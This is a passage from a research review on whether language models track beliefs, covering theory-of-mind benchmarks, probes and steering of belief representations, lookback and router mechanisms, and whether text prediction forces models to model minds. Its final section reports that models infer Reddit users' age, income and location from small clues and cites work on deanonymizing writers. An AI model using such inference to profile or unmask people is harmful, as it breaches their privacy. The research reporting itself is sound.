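In tests by You and colleagues, average accuracy rose to 60.5 per cent on fourth-order questions and 57.9 per cent on fifth-order ones when the models could reason before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 35 to 89 per cent on these questions when it was given seven options to choose from, while GPT-6 Sol hardly changed. The options may have let Claude eliminate wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the higher figure overstates its ability or the lower one understates it.

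In all these tests the model only observes, but in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games themselves. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the employee does well by predicting what the employer will do. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's depth of reasoning varied between blocks of 40 rounds. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to match and outperformed people.

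A good result in these games doesn't prove that the player is working out what the opponent thinks. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, earned more when it had to predict the employer's choice before each move, even though its predictions were worse than chance. In addition, the opponents were computer programs, and learning how an unknown program responds to your moves doesn't obviously require the idea of a belief. Engineers solve the same kind of problem when they work out how a pump or motor responds to its inputs.

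*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested whether models and people could give other agents particular beliefs through their actions. Both were worse at producing false beliefs than true ones. Older models also had more trouble when the goal was a belief about another agent's belief, but the newest models and the human participants did not.

Frontier models track one person's beliefs well in ordinary stories and can act on what they infer. When beliefs are nested four or five deep, they answer more than half of the questions correctly if they can reason before answering. Their remaining mistakes in short stories are mostly about what someone would see.

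### Passing for the wrong reasons

Kosinski's dilemma depends on the assumption that a test which works for children must also work for machines. Hu and colleagues reject this assumption using the example of the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognised itself, or that the test was worthless for animals.

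Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing them the way people do, and this distinction explains much of the dispute. Most of the evidence that models have theory of mind is about their answers, while most of the evidence against it comes from altered stories and is about how they compute those answers, so both sides can be right. Neither kind of evidence establishes the stronger claim that a model has something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and runs it backwards to infer beliefs from actions.

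A model could pass these tests without tracking what anyone believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Developers may also train a commercial model on the examples it failed, so that it passes them next time without learning anything general. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), recommends the approach of researchers who study animals, which is to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations and build the case gradually from different kinds of evidence.

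*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the use of theory of mind into two steps. You first have to notice that the situation calls for thinking about somebody's mind, and how deeply, and then work out what that person believes. A question such as "Where will Sally look?" removes the first step and leaves something close to a logic puzzle. When Wagner and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many layers of belief various test questions involved, it was nearly always right, so the difficulty of those questions lay in the second step. The client who wants a footbridge to "feel safe" gives no cue to think about anyone's mind, so a model with perfect scores on false-belief stories might still treat the request as a matter of load limits.

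### Failing for the wrong reasons

Bloom and German's point that passing a false-belief task takes more than theory of mind applies even more to altered stories. As Hu and colleagues note, these can also require a model to understand unfamiliar words or reason about physical objects, and as models improve, researchers have to make the stories more complicated to find errors.

Turning a scene into text creates a problem because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, whereas a child watching two dolls can ignore what doesn't matter. Ullman's story with the cat in plain view still includes the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. This is true but odd to mention if John can see the cat, so it may suggest to a reader that he is about to look in the wrong place.

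Sometimes a model fails because of what its developers have trained it to do. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen models statements such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asked whether the speaker believed it. The correct answer is yes. When the stated belief was false, the models answered correctly 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent when the false belief belonged to James or Mary. The logic is the same in both cases, so the models could evidently represent a belief that differed from the facts. One plausible explanation is that they had learned to correct their users, and so answered whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis instead of whether the user believed it does.

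### What a pass or a failure shows about separability

A strong engineering model that reliably passes new and varied tests of belief tracking isn't an example of engineering competence without belief tracking. It hardly matters here whether the model reaches its answers the way a human would. If it can predict where someone with a false belief will look for an object, it might also predict which crack a bridge inspector will miss. But passing doesn't show that the model needs belief tracking for engineering, or that the two abilities share any neurons. It may still be possible to remove belief tracking without harming the model's engineering, or to teach a model engineering without belief tracking.

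How a model passes these tests could matter a great deal for removing theory of mind. A study by You and colleagues had models list only the events in each story, who knew about each one, and who knew that they knew. A short program then looked up the answer in the list. This raised accuracy on fourth-order questions from 60.5 to 83.2 per cent, even for models that could reason first. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly.

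The program contains nothing about minds except a rule for who has access to which information, and engineers use similar rules. An engineer debugging a network of servers has to work out which server holds an outdated copy of a file, and which has an outdated record of what another server holds. If a language model uses the same general bookkeeping for Sally as for servers, deleting that bookkeeping would probably damage its debugging too. Deleting only its knowledge of what people can see and hear might do less harm. Test scores don't show whether a given model relies on the general bookkeeping or on that knowledge of people.

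A failure is harder to interpret. If an excellent engineering model fails a false-belief test, it might not have understood the scene, it might have done better with a list of options, or, like the chess network Maia-2, it might contain the relevant information without using it. Even if none of these explains the failure, people may fail in the same way. Many competent human engineers would presumably fail the fourth-order questions despite having a theory of mind.

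To support the claim that engineering and theory-of-mind scores separate, researchers would also need to find the pattern across many models. Hou and colleagues compared their 54 models on thirteen psychological tasks, two of which were about other people's minds. A single dimension, closely tied to model size, accounted for much of the variation in scores. Grouping the tasks by psychological category, such as memory or social reasoning, predicted the scores of unfamiliar model families no better than grouping them at random. These results give no sign that the social tasks measure an ability that varies independently. However, none of the thirteen tasks tested engineering, so the study lacks the most important comparison, between engineering and theory of mind.

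The most informative failure would be a model correctly answering questions about where things are and what an outdated drawing shows, but failing when a person believes the same outdated information. If this pattern held across several formats and unfamiliar stories, it would be good evidence that the model lacked belief tracking in particular, though the model might still be good at guessing what people want.

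## Do language models represent other people's beliefs internally?

Language models internally represent the beliefs of characters in short stories. Researchers can read a character's belief from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and can change the model's answer by altering those numbers. They have also worked out much of how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts of the story. The model's method resembles the way a programmer keeps track of variables, so models might use the same mechanism to trace code.

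### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, without changing the network. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the activation were only two numbers, (2, 1), with weights *w* of (1.5, −1) and a constant *b* of −0.5, the total would be 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. Real activations contain far more numbers. To find *w* and *b*, researchers label each training example 1 or 0 and adjust both until the probabilities come close to the labels. They then test the probe on new examples. Karvonen used probes to estimate the strength of chess players.

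A probe with thousands of weights might learn the task itself instead of reading something that the network has already worked out. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels. These labels have nothing to do with what the network represents, so any success belongs to the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives the resulting measure:

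selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that gets 80 per cent on the real labels and 50 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 30 points, which is good evidence that the network represents the information. If it got 78 per cent on the random labels, its score on the real labels would be very little evidence of that.

This control doesn't catch a probe that reads the wrong information. The risk is especially high with beliefs because most beliefs are true, so a probe that seems to read what somebody believes may only be reading what is true. Researchers therefore give every example two labels, one for what is true and one for what the character believes. In one story from the BigToM test set, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

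| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe that read only the truth would get Noor's belief right in the first two rows, where the belief is true, and wrong in the last two, where it is false. So, as with Sally's marble, only the false-belief cases show whether the probe is reading the belief or the truth. The training data still needs both true and false beliefs, because a probe trained only on false ones could read the truth and reverse it.

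Mixing the versions also helps show whether the network has combined the truth of the statement with whether Noor saw the swap. Her belief depends on the combination, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of what the activation records. If the activation recorded the two facts only separately, the probe could get at most three of the four rows right, so accuracy well above 75 per cent suggests that the network has already combined them.

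### Finding beliefs and changing them

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used these stories to probe Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. They looked at its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many heads, in all but the first few layers, revealed whether the statement was true. Most revealed nothing about what the character believed, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80 per cent accuracy. (Zhu and colleagues treat the first label as the model's own belief. Whether models have beliefs of their own is a separate question, which Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, investigated with similar probes.)

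*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this to twelve models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Even in the smallest, a probe could identify what was actually true in the story with 95 per cent accuracy. Probes for the character's belief were less accurate, at around 60 per cent for Pythia-12B and 80 per cent for Llama-2-13B, which is about the same size but was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Training a model to follow instructions or hold conversations raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.

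They called these representations brittle because small changes to the text made them harder to decode. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy for the character's belief, while accuracy for the truth stayed high.

Both groups tested whether models use this information by steering them, which means adding to a model's activations while it answers. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative heads in the direction their probe associated with a false statement that the character believes. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after steering. "Both" means the model got both versions of a story right.

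| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

Random directions made almost no difference, so the direction mattered. The last column shows that steering affected the two models differently. Mistral got better at telling when the character was mistaken. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to say she was mistaken, which helped with one version of each story and hurt with the other. The direction that Zhu and colleagues found for questions about beliefs also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30 to 40 per cent when it had to predict what a mistaken character would do.

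Bortoletto and colleagues instead computed the average difference between activations for contrasting continuations of the same story, and added it to the activations at every token of the answer. Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 84 to 97 per cent on true beliefs, from 56 to 94 on false ones, and from 47 to 91 on answering both correctly. A preference for one kind of answer couldn't have raised all three scores.

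*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found heads of the same kind in a model that takes video as input. But probes can also read the state of things that have no mind. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used them to recover the final contents of beakers from models that had read how those contents changed. To learn whether models handle beliefs differently from other states, researchers had to find out how models compute beliefs.

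### Looking up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

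The model finds Carla's answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs, and found them for characters and containers in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink. This happens in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks pass to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these copies to the ones stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's mark, which means "second drink".
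4. In layers 52 to 56, the model uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a reference, leaves one beside information it may need, and uses the other to find that information later. Programmers do the same with a pointer, a value that records where another value is stored.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories and replaced the activation at the last token of the first run with the one from the second. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activation already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer was "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation at that stage encodes only "first drink", and in the first story that was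 Bob's beer. Loose associations between characters and drinks would not be expected to produce that mistake.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback. It creates a mark for that sentence and, at later tokens, uses the mark between layers 24 and 31 to retrieve information about Carla. Copying the relevant activations from a story where Bob can observe Carla to one where he can't changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Stories with only two characters can't distinguish all the possibilities, so it is uncertain exactly what the model retrieves.

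This is good evidence of a systematic method, but each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly. The results therefore show how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does. Prakash and colleagues also analysed Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and found that the mechanism extends to stories from BigToM.

### Choosing between belief and reality

Bob and Carla's beliefs can be incomplete but are never false. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied what happens when a belief contradicts the facts, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families.

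Steele and colleagues first searched for a small part of the activation that controls which colour the model gives for Anna's belief. When they copied this part from another example, the model answered with that example's colour. The same part also controlled answers about reality, 87 to 95 per cent as strongly. The model therefore stores both colours in the same kind of slot, which they call the value slot. This slot doesn't determine whether a colour belongs to Anna's belief or to the world.

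A second part, called a router, makes that choice at the end of the question. To test whether the router selects a colour or carries one itself, a belief router was taken from a sentence about a different object in a third colour and inserted into a question that the model would normally answer with the true colour, red. The model always switched to blue, the colour Anna believed, and never gave the third colour. Disabling the belief router in OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on beliefs from 96 per cent to zero. Disabling the wrong router, or a random part of the same size, barely reduced it.

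These experiments also show how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief or from reality. But the slot at that word, which controls the answer, worked almost identically in both cases. Deleting what the probe found might therefore have left the model's answers about beliefs unchanged.

Steele and colleagues also separated beliefs that the text states from beliefs that the model has to infer. Suppose Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. When the text stated her belief outright, adding a sentence about what someone saw hardly ever changed the answer. Even so, both kinds of belief end up largely in the same slot. Three models with 3 billion parameters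 couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character saw, while three with 7 billion could.

### Would tracing a program take the same machinery?

A program might have two functions, *beam* and *column*, each with its own variable called *load*, set to 3 in *beam* and 8 in *column*. To say what *load* is in *column*, you have to bind function, variable and value together, then use the function and variable to look up the value. The story of Bob and Carla has the same structure, with characters in place of functions, containers in place of variables and drinks in place of values, so the lookback uses a character only as one part of the address for a drink.

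Prakash and colleagues say that models use variable binding to reason about beliefs. They cite a network trained on symbolic programs that developed variable binding in three phases, starting with shallow heuristics and ending with a systematic method. But their own experiments use stories, so they don't show that the same heads and layers handle code.

The router separates belief from fact, so it looks like a better candidate for something special to minds, but it also largely works on other kinds of context. Steele and colleagues tested this in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026). In their examples, a cup had one colour in reality and another in a painting, in a dream, yesterday, in somebody's belief, or "if things were different". They trained a router on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average scores in three small models were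 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89, where 0 means it did no better than a random part of the same size and 1 means it did as well as on the original context. Belief was no more separate from hypothetical contexts than other kinds of context were.

Engineers need most of these contexts. They compare yesterday's drawing with today's and ask how a frame would behave if the load doubled. If models use the same mechanism to process "the engineer believes the beam is steel" and "if the beam were steel", removing it would severely impair their ability to design.

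Steele and colleagues argue that their router is distinct from binding. Accuracy didn't steadily fall as they increased the number of contexts from one to four, whereas binding gets worse as a text mentions more things. This means that belief tracking depends on at least two general mechanisms, not that the router is specific to minds.

It may be too early to conclude that belief tracking is nothing but general bookkeeping, because the companion paper's main tests used models of about 3 billion parameters and sentences that state the belief outright. Those tests don't cover the step from what people see to what they believe, which is much more central to theory of mind. The lookback for "Bob can observe Carla" covers part of that step, but only when the story states who can see whom. Readers usually have to work this out from general knowledge of what people can see, and working it out is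 the part of belief tracking that engineering could most likely do without.

The other is that a general mechanism can still have parts that a developer could disable separately. In the companion paper, a router for what someone *used to* believe had no effect on answers about what that person believes now, and vice versa, even though both used the same slot. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for, say, a belief and a painting could also be disabled separately. If so, disabling the first might not harm a model's ability to reason about hypothetical loads. *Mechanist* (2026) also found separate sets of heads for two belief states that a model has to coordinate, and traced their emergence to pretraining. Adjusting these heads improved the model's reasoning about beliefs and made only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. The intervention was precise, but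 improving an ability without side effects may be easier than deleting it without them.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) compares a theory of mind to a small programming language with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". It would contain only the principles that connect mental states with each other and with actions, and would get everything else, such as the fact that people can't walk through walls, from outside. Programmers often build such languages as libraries inside a general-purpose language like Python, so you can delete the library and keep Python, but not the reverse. In this analogy, the lookbacks and the value slot look like part of Python. The library, the part specific to theory of mind, would include the rule that people believe what they see. It would also include everything about desires, which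 these experiments on drinks and colours didn't test.

### How to tell the two readings apart

The most direct test would be to move a mechanism from stories into code. Suppose a program sets *limit* to 5, copies it to *saved*, and then changes *limit* to 7. The saved copy is now out of date, like Anna's belief about the cup. Researchers could take the belief router from a sentence about Anna and insert it when the model is about to report *limit*. If the model answers 5 instead of 7, and inserting random parts of the same size doesn't have this effect, then the same mechanism selects both outdated beliefs and outdated values. If the model still answers 7, the mechanisms are probably separate, but the model might handle code in different layers, so researchers would have to test more than one layer.

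A second test would disable the mechanism and compare how much performance drops on three sets of questions with the same structure: one about a mistaken person, one about an outdated drawing, and one about an outdated variable. Some researchers have started to study related abilities in this way. For example, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) includes entity tracking in the exploratory part of its search for the units behind theory of mind.

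If accuracy fell on all three sets, the mechanism would be general, and removing it would damage the model's engineering ability. If accuracy fell only for the mistaken person, the mechanism would be specific to reasoning about minds, and a developer could try to remove it. If accuracy fell for the person and the drawing but not for the variable, the model could still trace code, but it would be a poor engineer because it couldn't keep an outdated drawing separate from the current one.

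## Does learning to predict human text force a model to learn about minds?

The lookbacks and routers that language models use to track what characters believe formed during training, without anyone programming them, and pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. Many researchers find this unsurprising, because people write most text, and it is hard to predict what people will write without some idea of what they think and want. If they are right, a developer who pretrains an engineering model on human writing will probably also give it some theory of mind.

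### The argument

The argument has three premises:

- People write text, and what they write depends on what they believe and want.
- The best possible predictor of a text has to represent whatever produces it.
- Training moves a network towards the best possible predictor.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, states the first of these formally. An author with beliefs *B* and desires *D* forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*. The probability of an utterance is then a sum over all the states of mind that could have led to it:

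*P*(*U*) = Σ *P*(*B*, *D*) · *P*(*I* | *B*, *D*) · *P*(*U* | *I*)

A language model trains only on the text itself (*U*). But an author's earlier words are evidence about their beliefs (*B*), desires (*D*) and intentions (*I*), which affect what they write next. Someone who begins a forum post by blaming a bridge collapse on a government plot is unlikely to go on to discuss the fatigue life of the steel.

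The same applies to the people an author writes about. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has had only pretraining. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues say that writing this requires modelling what both characters believe and want.

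Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone asked for a few made-up words can say anything, but a predictor has to work out which words that person will make up. It also has to predict the mistakes that people make without trying. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". For most text, those processes include somebody's thoughts. Yudkowsky would still find it surprising if language models thought like people, since their task is so different from being a person.

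### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas built a small world with two sets of propositions, A and B, to show how a network could discover authors it hadn't been told about. A third of the authors believe only the propositions in A, a third only those in B, and a third all of them, including the ones that contradict each other. Each article in the world's encyclopedia lists ten propositions that a single, unnamed author believes.

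Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe could then identify the kind of author from the network's state at the fifth token, with 98 per cent accuracy on new articles. This information also affected the network's output. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A's articles, 89 per cent of the articles it generated fit A's beliefs.

The network learned about the authors because knowing the author made the rest of the article easier to predict. That supports the argument, but the authors in this world are only lists. Three machines that each stamp out a fixed range of parts would have produced the same data, and the network would have learned to tell them apart in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that prediction leads a network to represent hidden causes, but weaker evidence that it will represent them as minds. Andreas acknowledges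 that the experiments on real language models have found only limited aspects of beliefs, desires and intentions.

### What would a perfect predictor have to represent?

The premise about the best predictor has a mathematical version. In one example, a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a fair coin flip that gives either. A reader who starts at a random point and sees a 1 can't be sure whether it was the fixed 1 or the coin flip. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the coin gives a 1 only half the time. The next token therefore has a 2/3 chance of being a coin flip and a 1/3 chance of being the fixed 0, which makes a 0 twice as likely as a 1 overall. If the next token is also a 1, the reader knows where the process is, because only the fixed 1 followed by a coin flip can give two 1s in a row. The token after that has to be a 0.

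To predict as well as possible, you have to keep a running estimate like this of the hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call these estimates belief states. The beliefs are those of an ideal observer watching the process, not those of a character in a story. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on processes whose hidden states they knew. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the network's activations.

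In another process, some belief states led to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. A network that learned only what it needed to predict the next token could have merged these states. The trained network kept them distinct, even though its training scored only next-token predictions.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents that respond to each other. The agents are very simple automata, and each one's output is the other's input. A transformer trained on the record of their exchanges represented each agent's state in a separate part of its activations. When the researchers replaced one agent's part with the corresponding part from a different history, the transformer's predictions changed almost exactly as the theory predicted.

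Keeping the agents separate saves a great deal of space. Ten agents with three possible states each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. In the simplest case, a network that keeps the agents separate needs two numbers per agent, or twenty in all.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing formally that predicting a group leads to a model of each member. Two other results from Ehrlich and colleagues limit what it implies about people. First, they prove that any process with two interleaved streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other. A thermostat and a room would qualify, so a network can have separate models of "agents" without any notion of a mind. Second, they show that the separation between these models can break down when the network sees only a coarse record of the agents' behaviour. Human writing is a very coarse record of what people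 think and do, so a language model may well separate its models of different people less cleanly.

There is also evidence that a network can predict well without learning the theory that explains its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When the researchers tested what it had learned about the forces on the planets, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. A language model might similarly predict what people say without anything like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

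Tsvilodub and colleagues describe a dispute between sceptics, who see language models as "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce statistical patterns, and researchers who think that using language this well requires a model of the world. They point out that text gives less direct evidence about mental states than about grammar. A model can make some correct predictions from word statistics without reasoning about minds, and this may be enough to explain the modest sensitivity to belief that Trott and colleagues found in 14 of 41 models.

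The mathematics doesn't settle the dispute. If Linda's ignorance changes what happens next in the story, a perfect predictor has to respond differently to a version in which she knows. It could do this without a general concept of belief by using a vast table of stories and continuations, though no real network has room for one. Real networks are also far from perfect predictors. One commenter who defended Yudkowsky's post conceded that knowing the lowest possible error on a task doesn't help much in predicting the error a particular system will reach. Much therefore depends on how strongly training rewards tracking beliefs compared with everything else a network could learn.

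### How much is belief tracking worth?

A network's pretraining loss on each token, −log *p*, is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose that in a story, David is about to look for his wine, and the next word is either "garage" or "fridge". A network with no basis for favoring either word gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit whichever word comes next.

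A network that tracks David's beliefs might give 0.9 to the place where he thinks the wine is. If it is well calibrated, David looks there nine times out of ten, and the average cost is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Belief tracking therefore saves about 0.53 bits each time. But very few words in ordinary text depend on where someone with a particular belief will look. If one token in 100,000 does, which is only an assumption, the average saving is 0.53 / 100,000, or about 0.000005 bits per token. If a grammar rule saved just as much on one token in ten, its average saving would be 10,000 times as large.

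The saving is even smaller if the network has already learned a shortcut. Suppose it has learned that characters in stories tend to look for things where they left them, and this rule is right three times out of four.

| How the network predicts | Probability for the likelier place | Average cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Tracking beliefs | 0.90 | 0.47 |

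Replacing the shortcut with real belief tracking now saves only 0.34 bits instead of 0.53, so shortcuts reduce the incentive to learn anything better.

In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic, because beliefs affect much more than where people look for things, including what they ask, what they argue about and when they lie. Even a tiny average improvement in prediction can add up, since five trillion tokens of training text would contain 50 million of these words at the assumed rate. Still, the calculation suggests that a network will learn belief tracking late, after grammar and the plain facts of a story. Small networks may never learn it, because they presumably use their limited capacity for things that improve prediction more. Where belief tracking appears, it will probably be mixed with shortcuts.

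### When it appears in training

The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models, released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test these copies to see when an ability appears. In 2026, two groups did this with the 192 stories about David's wine and similar objects that Trott and colleagues had used.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. The model scored over 80 per cent after seeing only 0.05 per cent of its training text, and stayed at that level. It needed 12.5 per cent of the text, 250 times as much, to do better than chance on false-belief tests, and its scores on those tests kept fluctuating afterwards.

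Both model size and the amount of training text mattered. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott found that Pythia models of every size, up to 12 billion parameters, performed at chance overall. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, gained little from four trillion tokens of text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of pretraining. The Pythia models had read only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo 2 had read when Kouwenhoven and colleagues first saw it succeed, 12.5 per cent of the way through its training text. The larger Pythia models may therefore have stopped training too early.

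The largest OLMo 2 model in Rivière and colleagues' study, with 13 billion parameters, also learned to report the facts of a story before it learned to report characters' beliefs. The researchers gave it unfinished sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". It generally improved on these sooner than on sentences about where a character would look, and it reached a higher level of performance on them. You would expect this order if belief tracking builds on a situation model.

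The situation model had gaps, however. The model could usually identify who had moved an object to its new place, but not who had put it in the old one. In the wine story, it often named Marta instead of David as the person who put the wine in the garage. Working out David's false belief requires knowing that he put the wine there and that Marta moved it without him, so the model was apparently getting some of its right answers about David in another way.

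Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for the end of pretraining suggest what that way might be. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OLMo 2 models of four sizes, measured in billions of parameters. Each story ended either with what David "thinks" or with where he "goes" to get the wine.

| | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David was away, "goes" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| David was away, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
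| David saw the move, "goes" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| David saw the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

The top row is the hardest test because David is mistaken and the word "thinks" doesn't appear as a hint. The model with 7 billion parameters did much worse than guessing. It got almost all of these wrong, nearly always naming where the wine really was. Rivière and colleagues found that the model with 13 billion parameters averaged 29.5 per cent on this test over pretraining, rose slightly above chance only at the end, and then improved markedly in post-training.

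The bottom row should be the easiest, since David knows everything the reader knows. But the larger models did badly on it because they had learned to treat "thinks" as a sign that somebody is mistaken. Rivière and colleagues found that late in pretraining, the model with 13 billion parameters suddenly got worse at the easiest test just as it got better at the hardest. Some of its apparent progress on false beliefs was therefore probably a growing tendency to name the old location regardless of what David had seen.

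Kouwenhoven and colleagues produced the effect of "thinks" without using the word. They steered a model with the average difference between its activations for "thinks" and "goes" stories. On "goes" stories, this steering improved the model's performance when David was mistaken and worsened it when he wasn't.

David's ignorance also affected answers about Marta. She moved the wine, so she always knows where it is, but when David was away, the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters tended to predict that Marta, too, would look in the old place. The model mixed up two people in a short story, even though it was trained on human text and is much larger than Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers, which had kept two simple agents separate.

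These results fit the calculation in bits quite well. Belief tracking came late, required a large network and a lot of text, and appeared alongside a shortcut. The two studies used the same stories and largely the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. They also provide little evidence about the limits of pretraining, since frontier models now correctly answer questions about simple stories like these. Those models have had a great deal of post-training, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from predicting text.

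### Working out who wrote the text

An author's age, home town, education and mood slightly affect almost every word they write, while few words depend on someone's false belief. A network should therefore improve its predictions far more by estimating these facts about the author than by tracking beliefs.

A writer's opinion seems to be relatively easy to learn from text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was primitive by today's standards and still made serious grammatical mistakes, but one of its neurons indicated whether the reviewer liked the product. That neuron predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy, although the network had never seen the ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable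 reviews.

Modern language models can infer much more about a writer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including age, income, occupation and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4 inferred that one commuter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. Tools that remove personal information from text didn't prevent such guesses, because they left regional slang and other small clues.

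Staab and colleagues had no independent record of who the users were. They worked out the right answers themselves by reading the comments, sometimes using a search engine, so the 85 per cent measures agreement with careful human readers. Researchers have since gone beyond profiling authors, as Staab and colleagues did, to identifying anonymous writers, as in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes profiling an author from picking the author out of a set of candidates.

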